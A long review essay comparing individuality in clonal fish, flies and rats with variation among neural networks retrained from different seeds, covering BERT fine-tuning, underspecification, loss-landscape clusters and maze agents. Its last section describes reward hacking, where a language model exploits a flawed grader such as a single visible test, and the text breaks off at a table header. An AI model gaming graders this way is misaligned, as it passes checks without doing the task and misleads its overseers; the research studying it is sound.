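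Biologists summarise such tests by repeatability, the share of all variation that lies between individuals. It equals V(b) / (V(b) + V(w)), where V(b) is the variance between individuals and V(w) is the variance within an individual from one test to the next. Identical fish should have a repeatability near zero. Among these 94 fish it was roughly 0.3, and it did not differ detectably between the fish isolated at birth and those that had spent weeks with siblings. Clones can evidently develop individual differences without direct contact with other fish.

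A repeatability of 0.3 also means that two tests of the same fish should correlate at about 0.3. This consistency is real but modest. It is well below the correlations of 0.8 and more between two-day blocks of training in Iliescu and colleagues' rats, although a block averages over many trials and should be steadier than a single swim. More strikingly, the clones varied about as much as the Atlantic mollies, which are not clones, that Bierbach and colleagues had measured in a similar way. Removing the genetic differences seems to have removed little of the variation.

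The fish were not completely isolated. Only a sponge separated the four compartments of a tank, so water and smells passed between them. The fish may also have experienced slightly different temperatures or received slightly different amounts of food. Bierbach and colleagues think such small differences might be enough to make the fish develop differently. They suggest that individuality may be an inevitable and perhaps unpredictable outcome of development.

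Later work traced individual differences to an earlier age. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* notes that clonal fish already differ in activity on their first day of life, which leaves little time for experience to have caused the differences. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* concludes that individuality begins with processes before birth, although behaviour continues to change afterwards.

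However, a difference present at birth may be due to the mother rather than to chance in the individual fish. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 newborn mollies for 12 hours a day over four weeks. The 13 mothers belonged to one clonal lineage and had grown up in similar conditions, yet the mother's identity accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the offspring's swimming speed. Differences between offspring of the same mother accounted for only 6 per cent. For time spent near a refuge, the mother accounted for 2 per cent and the individual for 27 per cent. Fast-swimming mothers did not have fast-swimming offspring, so the mother's influence probably came through something like hormones or the nutrients supplied to the eggs.

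Because siblings share their mother's influence, a brood is more like several networks that continue training from the same partly trained weights than like networks trained from independent seeds. Researchers who use few mothers can mistake this influence for individuality. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that this explains why earlier work on the species found swimming speed to be more repeatable than their own study did.

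Gallagher and colleagues kept about half of their fish in water that carried the scent of a predator. These fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to the refuge than the rest, but varied just as much among themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that individuality originates before birth. The result is compatible with that, but chance events after birth would produce it too if they had nothing to do with predators. Repeatability began low in both groups and rose over the four weeks, to more than 0.5 for refuge use, which fits gradual divergence at least as well as an origin before birth.

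### Fruit flies and chance in brain wiring

Fruit flies provide the clearest case of developmental noise, because experimenters have traced a difference in behaviour to a difference in wiring. They put a single fly on a platform surrounded by water, with a black stripe out of reach on either side, and the fly walks back and forth between the stripes. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander, and each fly behaves consistently from day to day, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 between tests. Flies from two strains inbred for 20 generations varied no less than ordinary flies. When the experimenters bred from the three pairs with the narrowest paths and the three with the widest, the two sets of offspring walked alike.

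The wiring belongs to a cluster of visual neurons that connect the two halves of the brain. As the brain forms, each neuron sends its fibre to one of two regions on the opposite side, and a partly random competition between neighbouring cells determines which one. The number of fibres that reach one of these regions, the medulla, ranges from 6 to 23, and it often differs between the left and right sides of the same brain. The two sides share their genes and nearly all their surroundings, so neither genes nor surroundings can easily explain the difference. The wiring does not change in adult flies.

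The experimenters tested 103 flies and then examined their brains. Flies with more asymmetric wiring to the medulla walked narrower paths, and the correlation of -0.67 accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation. The experimenters had compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy. Some of those 1,332 pairs will correlate by chance, but a chance correlation this strong is unlikely in so many flies. When they silenced the neurons, the correlation vanished. They also created an artificial asymmetry by depriving flies of sight in one eye, and the paths became narrower. The flies chosen for this had unusually wide paths, which would tend to narrow on a second test anyway, but the same change appeared across all 79 flies tested.

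So chance in development can produce lasting individual differences, and in this case an observer could estimate a fly's behaviour from its wiring, much as one might hope to estimate a network's preference from its weights. But a fly doesn't have to learn to walk towards a stripe, whereas a rat has to learn what the lever means, and a network's initial weights affect its final behaviour only through training. The fly experiments therefore don't show whether developmental noise can influence which of two responses an animal learns.

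### Random seeds as a counterpart of developmental noise

In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) want biologists to use reinforcement learning to study how individuals come to differ. They object to the habit of training a model from several seeds and reporting only the best or average result. In a table matching biological mechanisms with computational ones, they list random seeds as a counterpart of developmental noise.

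Random choices of action can send training runs in different directions, but Govoni and colleagues consider it unclear whether randomness alone can consistently produce individual differences as wide as those in animals. One reason they give is that researchers have devised many methods that explicitly reward an agent for novelty or variety, which would be odd if ordinary training on reward produced stable differences by itself. This argument seems weak because, as Govoni and colleagues themselves explain, researchers mostly use such methods to help an agent find rare rewards. The need for them is little evidence of how much retrained agents differ. For learned proxies, the differences also need not be wide, because a seed only has to tip a network from one cue to another that earns the same reward.

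The pairing is also loose, because the same row of the table includes exploration and feedback between agent and environment. The row therefore mixes noise in development with differences in experience, which the experiments on clones try to separate. The proposal includes no experiment that measures both kinds of variation. Govoni and colleagues mention their own simulations, in which evolutionary algorithms found a range of equally successful strategies, and say that nobody has yet tested whether the range persists when each agent learns individually.

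A direct test would need matching experiments in animals and networks. The animal experiment would use clones from many mothers, housed apart from an early age and tested again weeks later. James and colleagues' mice come closest to this. The network experiment would train many agents on a task with two equally rewarded cues, varying the initial weights in one set of agents and the exploratory moves in another. Repeatability still would not be directly comparable, because a finished network's weights stay fixed, so even a slight difference between seeds would give a perfect score of 1 on a repeated test. The network's tests would have to vary, as an animal's conditions do from day to day, before the two scores could be compared.

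## Classifiers and language models trained repeatedly with different seeds

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes three experiments from 2018 in which researchers trained many copies of a network that differed only in their random seeds. One team trained 50 copies to replace symbols in a sequence. The copies consistently scored above 99 per cent on in-distribution cases, but on one out-of-distribution test their scores ranged from nearly 0 to over 90 per cent. Another team trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some kinds learned the same rule every time, while in others some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other. In the largest experiment, most of the 5,000 copies failed to combine what they had learned in new ways, but a few succeeded.

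In these artificial tasks, the researchers had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data so that two cues would agree. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether copies would differ as much after training on ordinary English.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. In 100 separate runs, they fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began with the same BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that outputs the answer.

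On new MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the pairs on average. But a network can do well on MNLI while making little use of word order, because a sentence and its implications tend to share many words. To find out whether the copies used shared words as a proxy for implication, the team tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The words are the same, but neither sentence implies the other, so a network that relies only on shared words will get every such pair wrong.

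The table shows the copies' accuracy on five kinds of pair in which all the words match but the implication fails.

| What distinguishes the sentences | Lowest copy (%) | Average (%) | Highest copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| A prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| A relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9 | 33 | 67 |
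| A conjunction ("the doctors saw the presidents and the tourists") | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| A passive verb ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The best copy got 66 per cent of the swapped pairs right, so none had fully learned to use word order. But the better copies were using it to some extent, because guessing would get only about half of the swapped pairs and half of the genuine implications right, and every copy got at least 93 per cent of the genuine implications right when the words matched. The copies therefore ranged from complete to partial reliance on the proxy.

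Nearly every copy in the last row failed on passives, so a researcher who tested only those sentences would have concluded that the seed makes no difference. Whether a batch of networks shows individual differences depends on which conflict test is used. Similarly, rats that respond differently to a lever cue all goal-track when the cue is a tone.

### Vision, medicine and gender stereotypes

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in a wider range of systems. They trained each system several times with small changes, usually just a new seed. They checked that the copies performed about equally well on in-distribution data, then tested them on data that differed from it.

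In one batch, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test.

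Those results show that the copies differ, but not which features each one uses. A language experiment by the same team was closer to a conflict test. The team fine-tuned BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". The difference between the two ratings shows which sex the copy associates with doctors. The team repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the actual percentage of women in each profession. A copy that did not use gender would have a correlation near zero.

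Across 100 copies, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy on the intended task, measured as agreement with human ratings, ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. It was weakly related to the use of gender (rank correlation 0.21), so a copy could do the task well whether it relied on the stereotype strongly or fairly weakly.

The 100 copies came from five versions of BERT, which the team had trained from scratch with different seeds and then fine-tuned 20 times each. Copies from the same version tended to resemble one another, particularly on a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Gallagher and colleagues' mollies showed a similar family resemblance. McCoy and colleagues had suspected that their copies would have varied more if BERT's original training had also differed. The result from the five versions supports their suspicion, but five is too few to show how much the original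 training contributes.

D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether a copy that relies on one shortcut tends to rely on others. They fine-tuned the five versions of BERT on MNLI, again 20 times each, and ran a series of tests on the 100 copies. Some tests introduced spelling mistakes, others added antonyms or irrelevant phrases, and one was the full set of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues had used. Scores on that set correlated with scores on the other tests at between about -0.1 and 0.2. When two tests targeted the same weakness in different kinds of text, the correlation could reach 0.8.

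Sign-tracking in rats was similarly specific. It carried over to working for the same lever, but not to another food or to places associated with cocaine. Neither case suggests a general tendency to follow proxies. The evidence for networks is inconclusive, because a test will correlate weakly with any other measure if the copies' scores hardly vary or vary mostly by chance.

### Different solutions in different regions

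McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many settings of a network's weights that meet the training objective equally well, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. Researchers often describe this as a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Training moves the network downhill. Two copies with equally low loss may be in the same valley or in two valleys separated by a ridge.

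Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such ridges between McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. They blended the weights of two copies, θ(A) and θ(B), using the formula αθ(A) + (1 − α)θ(B), where α is the share taken from A. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. They measured the loss at points along this line. There is a ridge if the loss rises well above what one would expect from the losses at the two ends.

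Averaging the weights of two networks that each solve a problem perfectly can produce a bad network if their solutions are incompatible. For example, a network with a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)² has zero loss at both w = 1 and w = −1. Averaging these weights gives w = 0, where the loss is 1.

The team first compared the five copies that had done best on the matching-word pairs with the five that had done worst. Blends within either group kept a low loss, but blends of a good copy and a bad one crossed a ridge of higher loss. The team then measured the ridges between copies across the batch, using only ordinary MNLI sentences, and sorted the copies into two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster tended to rely on a proxy that treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Copies in the larger cluster used grammatical structure, but many relied on a different proxy, which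 treated a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. Under this proxy, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

Copies of BERT trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing also fell into clusters, which differed in how they handled rearranged words. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, copies outside the main cluster were extremely rare.

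Juneja and colleagues note that the relation between position and behaviour is continuous, so separate valleys do not prove that networks come in distinct types. Copies near the edge of the better cluster behave a little more like those in the other. The clusters also differed somewhat in their ordinary MNLI scores, so the solutions were not exactly equally rewarded. The finding may not extend far beyond language. Studies of image classifiers have mostly found that runs end up in the same valley, once researchers account for networks that perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Juneja and colleagues tried to match their copies' neurons and found no reordering that improved the fit, so the ridges between the copies are probably real.

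### Whether networks form types

A clearer test of whether networks fall into types needs two exact rules that agree throughout training, as in the bracket task. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used the task of turning an English statement into a question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause and is the correct rule in English.

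The two rules gave the same result for every question the networks saw in training. The conflict test used statements like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A network scores 100 per cent if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0 if it always follows the linear one.

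The training data also included statements for the network to copy unchanged, and these influenced which rule it learned. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Predicting the verb in such a sentence requires tracking grammatical structure, which encourages the hierarchical rule. In other statements, any extra clause came at the end, which encourages the linear rule. The experimenters made five mixtures of the two kinds and trained 50 networks on each.

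When one kind of statement dominated, most networks learned the corresponding rule. With a less one-sided mixture, such as 10 per cent of the statements favouring the linear rule, the seed mattered more. Some networks settled fully on one rule and scored near 100 per cent on the conflict test, some settled fully on the other and scored near 0, and the rest kept switching between the rules during training.

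Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the two peaks are clear only if one leaves out the networks that never settled. Removing the middle of a distribution can easily make networks look as if they fall into distinct types, but the researchers excluded networks for being unstable, not for having middling scores. Stable networks could still have followed neither rule, as some did in another experiment. When the statements for copying had fewer than five different grammatical structures, networks settled without committing to a rule, apparently because they had memorised particular structures. The absence of stable networks in the middle is therefore a real finding, but it holds only for training data with enough variety.

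*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the question task with 80 seeds and twice as many training steps. The scores of three-layer networks formed a single peak at around 70 per cent, so these networks applied neither rule consistently. The scores of six-layer networks formed two peaks, with most at 100 per cent and some at 0, even though 90 per cent of the statements for copying favoured the hierarchical rule.

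A percentage score can turn mild preferences into peaks, so the team also measured the loss on the conflict sentences. The loss depends on how much probability the network assigns to each word of the correct answer, and it isn't capped the way a percentage is. The six-layer networks still formed two groups, which the team confirmed with Hartigan's dip test, a measure of how far a set of values departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. The two peaks in rats may be due more to the scoring, so the evidence for distinct types is stronger in these networks.

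Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in other tasks. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks either generalised well to the longer numbers or did badly. They also made 80 copies of a larger model, the half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, each with different random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

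These last experiments measure whether a network acquires a skill, not which of two equally rewarded cues it follows. A copy that never learns the multiple-choice format is more like a rat that fails to learn what the lever predicts than like a goal-tracker. The question task is the better comparison, but its evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial English. The copies of BERT, which learned from real sentences, seem to vary more along a continuum.

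### Whether a preference survives further training

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers stay distinct as their training continues. A network's preference stays fixed once training ends, so a fair comparison with the rats would test whether the preference lasts through further training.

Qin and colleagues measured this by testing each network every 2,000 steps as it trained. If Acc(t) is the accuracy on the conflict test at checkpoint t, and there are T checkpoints, the instability of the run is

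TV = (1/T) × the sum over all checkpoints of |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|

This quantity, called total variation, is the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. Training for 300,000 steps gives about 150 checkpoints, so a network that switches once from the linear rule to the hierarchical rule, with accuracy rising from 0 to 1, has a total variation of about 0.007. A network whose accuracy moves by 30 points at every checkpoint has a total variation of 0.3. A run with low total variation can therefore include one lasting change of rule but not repeated reversals.

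By this measure, some networks were very stable and others were not, although all of them kept nearly perfect in-distribution accuracy. That accuracy alone would not have revealed that a network was alternating between two ways of forming a question. The experiments on rats show nothing quite like this, as a rat's scores are usually similar from one day to the next.

In the runs on the original version of the data, all of the networks followed the linear rule by the time they had learned to answer the training questions. Some later began to move to the hierarchical rule, often with large swings on the way. Sign-trackers likewise move away from an early habit of visiting the food cup. But the rats probably formed that habit because they had eaten there before, whereas a network tends to learn simple patterns first.

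The experimenters gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. Any network will look stable once its weights have almost stopped changing, so stability at the end of a run is weak evidence of a firm preference. Some networks kept swinging despite the reduction, which is stronger evidence that their preferences were not firm.

Juneja and colleagues followed copies of BERT as they were fine-tuned to match questions. Copies that relied on shared words but lay near the border between clusters sometimes drifted into the better cluster. Copies nearer the middle of either cluster moved further in. A preference can therefore grow stronger with training, and its strength differs between copies that would receive the same label.

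Neither experiment changed what the cues predicted partway through training, whereas Iliescu and colleagues swapped the roles of two levers. Continued training on the same data does not penalize a rule that already gets every answer right. A harder test would add a few conflict sentences labeled with the correct answers and compare how quickly networks with the same initial preference lose it.

### How much of the variation is sampling noise

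Ordinary test scores give the strongest reason to doubt that seeds matter. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. The average score was 94.42 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Differences of that size have often separated competing methods in published research, so they might seem to show that some seeds produce better networks.

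Jordan checked this by splitting the 10,000 test pictures in half. If some networks were really better, those that did well on one half should also do well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with particular pictures.

The size of this effect follows from a simple assumption. Suppose a retrained network gets picture i wrong with probability ε(i), and that its error on one picture tells us nothing about its errors on others. Over n pictures, the variance of the score between runs will then be

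(1/n²) × the sum over all pictures of ε(i)(1 − ε(i))

For the CIFAR-10 networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The remaining variance, 0.149² − 0.145² ≈ 0.0012, reflects real differences in quality and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.034 points. Jordan's more exact calculation gives 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed standard deviation.

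Jordan's result undermines many casual claims about lucky seeds but, if anything, supports the comparison with rats. That comparison depends on networks that do equally well in training conditions and differ elsewhere, and the result shows that retrained networks can be even closer in performance than their test scores suggest.

Noise cannot explain how much the copies of BERT varied on conflict tests, which is the variation that matters for proxies. Even if the test had contained only 100 pairs with subject and object exchanged, independent errors would have produced a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and McCoy and colleagues found one of 17. D'Amour and colleagues made a similar check on their image classifiers by estimating how much the copies would vary if errors fell at random among them. The copies varied about as much as this predicts on ordinary photographs, but more on photographs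 of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, where chance would produce so large a spread only about twice in a thousand attempts.

Jordan also found more real variation when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points for similar photographs and 0.257 points for sketches, more than seven times as much. Jordan treats such tests as an exception to the main conclusion.

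Even so, a quarter of a point is small. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on the unusual photographs, against 2.4 on the coarsened ones. Out-of-distribution data therefore does not reliably reveal large differences between seeds. A broad test mixes many kinds of difficulty, and a network's advantage on some cases may cancel its disadvantage on others. The differences are largest when the test isolates one cue, as exchanging subjects and objects does.

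Jordan's other exception is unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the copies' true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Some copies had learned the task less well than others. The copies therefore differ in how much reward they earn, so they are not good counterparts of sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

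Earlier studies that Jordan reviews disagree about whether the starting weights or the order of the data contributes more to the variation. One of them found that changing a single bit in the starting weights made runs disagree as much as using a new seed did. Jordan got the same result, though it depended on how long training lasted. If training amplifies such tiny differences, it may not be possible to divide the variation neatly between weights and data order. Bierbach and colleagues suspected much the same of their clonal fish.

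### The effect of scale

Most of these networks are small by current standards, and larger ones might agree more. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies measure different things. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 complete training runs of language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was ordered and divided. Every model trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

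Models of the same size reached similar scores on standard multiple-choice tests and improved at similar points in training, so the choice of seed made little difference for most practical purposes. The only two clear outliers were both of the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

The models agreed less about individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa equals (P − E)/(1 − E), where P is the share of questions on which two models agree and E is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on the tests the team examined most closely. With four options that models choose equally often, E is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions. Models with similar total scores can therefore give different answers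 to many questions. These differences need not come from different proxies, however, because small models have low confidence on many questions and may be choosing at random.

The PolyPythias models also varied considerably on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mostly to unreliable tests, some of which are short or contain poor questions. That is a reasonable objection to D'Amour and colleagues, who interpreted similar variation in BERT as showing that the models relied on stereotypes to different degrees. But unreliable questions would not easily explain why copies fine-tuned from the same version of BERT resembled one another, so at least part of the variation in that experiment was probably real.

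D'Amour and colleagues had also tested a much larger image classifier, which was first trained on 300 million images. Its 30 copies shared the weights from that training and differed only in the later fine-tuning, but they were not consistently more alike than the 50 copies of ResNet-50. The standard deviation of their accuracy was lower on coarsened photographs (0.8 points compared with 2.4) but higher on photographs with reduced contrast (1.9 points compared with 0.8). The larger classifier was more accurate on both tests.

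Zhao and colleagues' results may explain why the effect of scale varies. For skills, larger networks tend to agree because more of them succeed. In the addition task, the share of successful networks rose gradually with size, although a researcher who trained only one network of each size might have seen a sudden jump. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, copies of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 split into two groups, but all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format.

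Extra layers had the opposite effect on the two ways of forming a question. The three-layer networks were alike because none followed either rule consistently, while the six-layer networks disagreed because they could follow either. Success at multiple choice lowers the training loss, so training pushes a more capable network to learn it, but the training questions don't favour either grammatical rule. More capacity may therefore remove differences in skill while leaving, or even increasing, differences in which proxy a network adopts. This inference comes from very small networks and may not hold for large language models, whose training data contain many more examples that separate one cue from another.

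### Comparisons with people

*A neural network walks into a lab* proposes using retrained networks to stand in for individual people, which requires the networks to differ in the ways that people do. Grammar is a difficult case for this proposal. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT developed different habits despite seeing the same sentences, whereas they point out that children learn much the same grammar even though they hear very different sentences. The claim about children rests on linguistic theory rather than a matched experiment, but it is hard to imagine a fluent adult who cannot tell from a sentence who visited whom.

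McCoy and colleagues suggest making networks more alike either by building in stronger assumptions about language, so that fewer solutions are equally easy to learn, or by training them on data that represent more kinds of sentence. Qin and colleagues' results favour the second approach, at least for their task. They did not change the network's design, and the questions remained compatible with both rules, but most networks learned the hierarchical rule when the other sentences were sufficiently varied and nearly all had a clause between subject and verb. None of the 50 networks trained without any such sentences learned it.

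The linguist David Lightfoot has argued that children can learn a rule from simple examples of it if the rest of what they hear is rich enough, and Qin and colleagues see their result as support for that view. The result also gives another reason people might agree where networks do not. Children hear questions alongside a great deal of other speech, much of which may help them work out the rule when the questions alone are ambiguous.

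## Reinforcement learning agents trained repeatedly with different seeds

Unlike the networks in the previous section, reinforcement learning agents influence their own training data, as rats do. Among experiments on such agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's is the closest to the rat design. They trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a coloured line in a small maze, then gave them a choice between two objects.

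### A choice test in a maze

The work started from a demonstration by Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. The agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, but the software shrank each picture before the agent received it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of five by five squares. It had pure colours and no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made large batches practical. They trained 100 agents in each main condition for ten million steps per agent, changing only the seed.

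Each training maze contained one line, and agents were rewarded only for reaching it. Colour and shape always identified the same object, so none of the mazes was "distinguishing" in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense. In the conflict test, every agent ran the same 1,000 new mazes. Each contained two objects that resembled the training line in different ways, such as a red line and a yellow gem, and reaching either one ended the trial.

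The experimenters measured competence by the average number of steps in a trial. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, and an agent moving at random needed about 96. Without this score, a randomly moving agent would look like a capable agent with no preference, because it reaches both objects about equally often.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference by the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. Even an agent that pursues only one object will sometimes step on the other along the way. When they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object in about 20 per cent of the mazes. They therefore count 80 per cent as a full preference for an object, 50 per cent as no preference, and 20 per cent as a full preference for the other object. If p is the share, (p − 0.5)/0.3 puts the score on roughly the same scale from -1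 to +1 as the rats' approach index.

Agents that had learned to reach a red line chose it over a green or blue line more than 80 per cent of the time, possibly because they treated the other line as a wall. A high score can therefore reflect avoidance of one object as well as attraction to the other.

### What looked like a preference for shape

The first 100 agents, which differed only in their seeds, learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference and remained just as competent. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, so some now seemed to follow shape and others colour.

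The explanation is that the agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by reading either the red or the green grid. The table shows which grids each object appears in against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
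| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that reads only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. The same agent can see both a green line and the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think it then prefers the line and so appears to follow shape. An agent that reads only the red channel would do the reverse. The training reward favours neither channel, so which one an agent uses is arbitrary.

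This account explains why an agent ignores an object it cannot see, but not fully why an agent that sees a green line and a yellow gem equally well in its channel would choose the line. Sensitivity to shape, or to the gem's extra red, must also affect the choice.

The background textures contained unequal amounts of red and green, which appears to explain why the first agents treated red and green lines differently. When 100 new agents were trained and tested on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines looked much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. Those without a strong preference resemble the intermediates among the rats, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test whether the scores had one peak or two. Agents that preferred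 the red line lost some competence in this test, unlike those that preferred the green line, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

### The same agent in different tests

If the choice of channel is a lasting property of an agent, it should show up in more than one test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used each agent's preference for the green line over the red one to predict its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. In their regression, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75.

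This is the closest thing in these experiments to a trait that carries over between tests. In Meyer and colleagues' rats, the approach index accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in how hard the animals worked to see the lever. The corresponding figure for the agents is somewhat higher, but the maze tests are also more alike than the rat tests. Both maze tests include the red line, and an agent that can't see red will pass it over in each. The result doesn't show whether an agent that relies on one channel also tends towards other kinds of proxy.

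The remaining 44 per cent is unlikely to be measurement error. With 1,000 mazes per test, the standard error of an agent's score is at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Some agents must have learned something other than a simple reliance on one channel. Agent-8894, named after its seed, chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on the green channel would have chosen the yellow gem over the red line, so Agent-8894 seems to have learned about shape as well as colour.

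Another batch fit the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background and expected them to behave alike, because the line appears only in the red channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain the split. The apparent avoidance of green lines in the same batch might be relevant, because an agent that avoids green would also avoid a yellow line, but the experimenters did not test this.

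### Rare agents, and what the seed changed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels and so allows more solutions. They gave each agent 11 different choice tests and searched the resulting 11,264 scores for outliers. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored blue. Agent-2505 had no colour preference but did well in every test.

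The experimenters describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500. That estimate is loose because one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000. Searching so many scores will also always turn up an agent that is extreme in some respect. The experimenters dismiss one finding, an agent whose colour preferences were circular, as almost certainly a statistical accident. But a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes is real for that agent, even if nobody knows how common such agents are.

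The seed determined both an agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained in, so the experiment cannot show which made an agent unusual. Training agents with identical initial weights in different mazes would help separate the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek extend their loose comparison with genes and environment to people whose behaviour is far from typical. They also ask whether developers should look for signs of outlier agents early in training.

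Later work on such agents has focused on the training procedure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's later behaviour, covering more than 100 training pipelines and testing agents in over 250 out-of-distribution environments. Comparing these pipelines is more like comparing rats with different upbringings than comparing littermates.

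### Reward hacking from one run to the next

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it to earn high reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Repeated runs usually start from the same trained model, so the seed mainly affects which answers the model tries. In this respect, these runs are more like McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT than the maze agents, whose weights were random at the start.

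These runs take a lot of computing time. In *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), each run with a fairly small model took an average of about 49 hours of graphics-processor time. Researchers therefore rarely train more than ten copies under the same conditions, and many train only three.

An appendix to *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports ten training runs with no safeguard against hacking. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote short programs. It could see one test for each program but not the others, and it earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for long code. After 120 training steps, the experimenters tested each copy of the model on 60 new problems.

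| Label | Runs | Passed the visible test (%) | Passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
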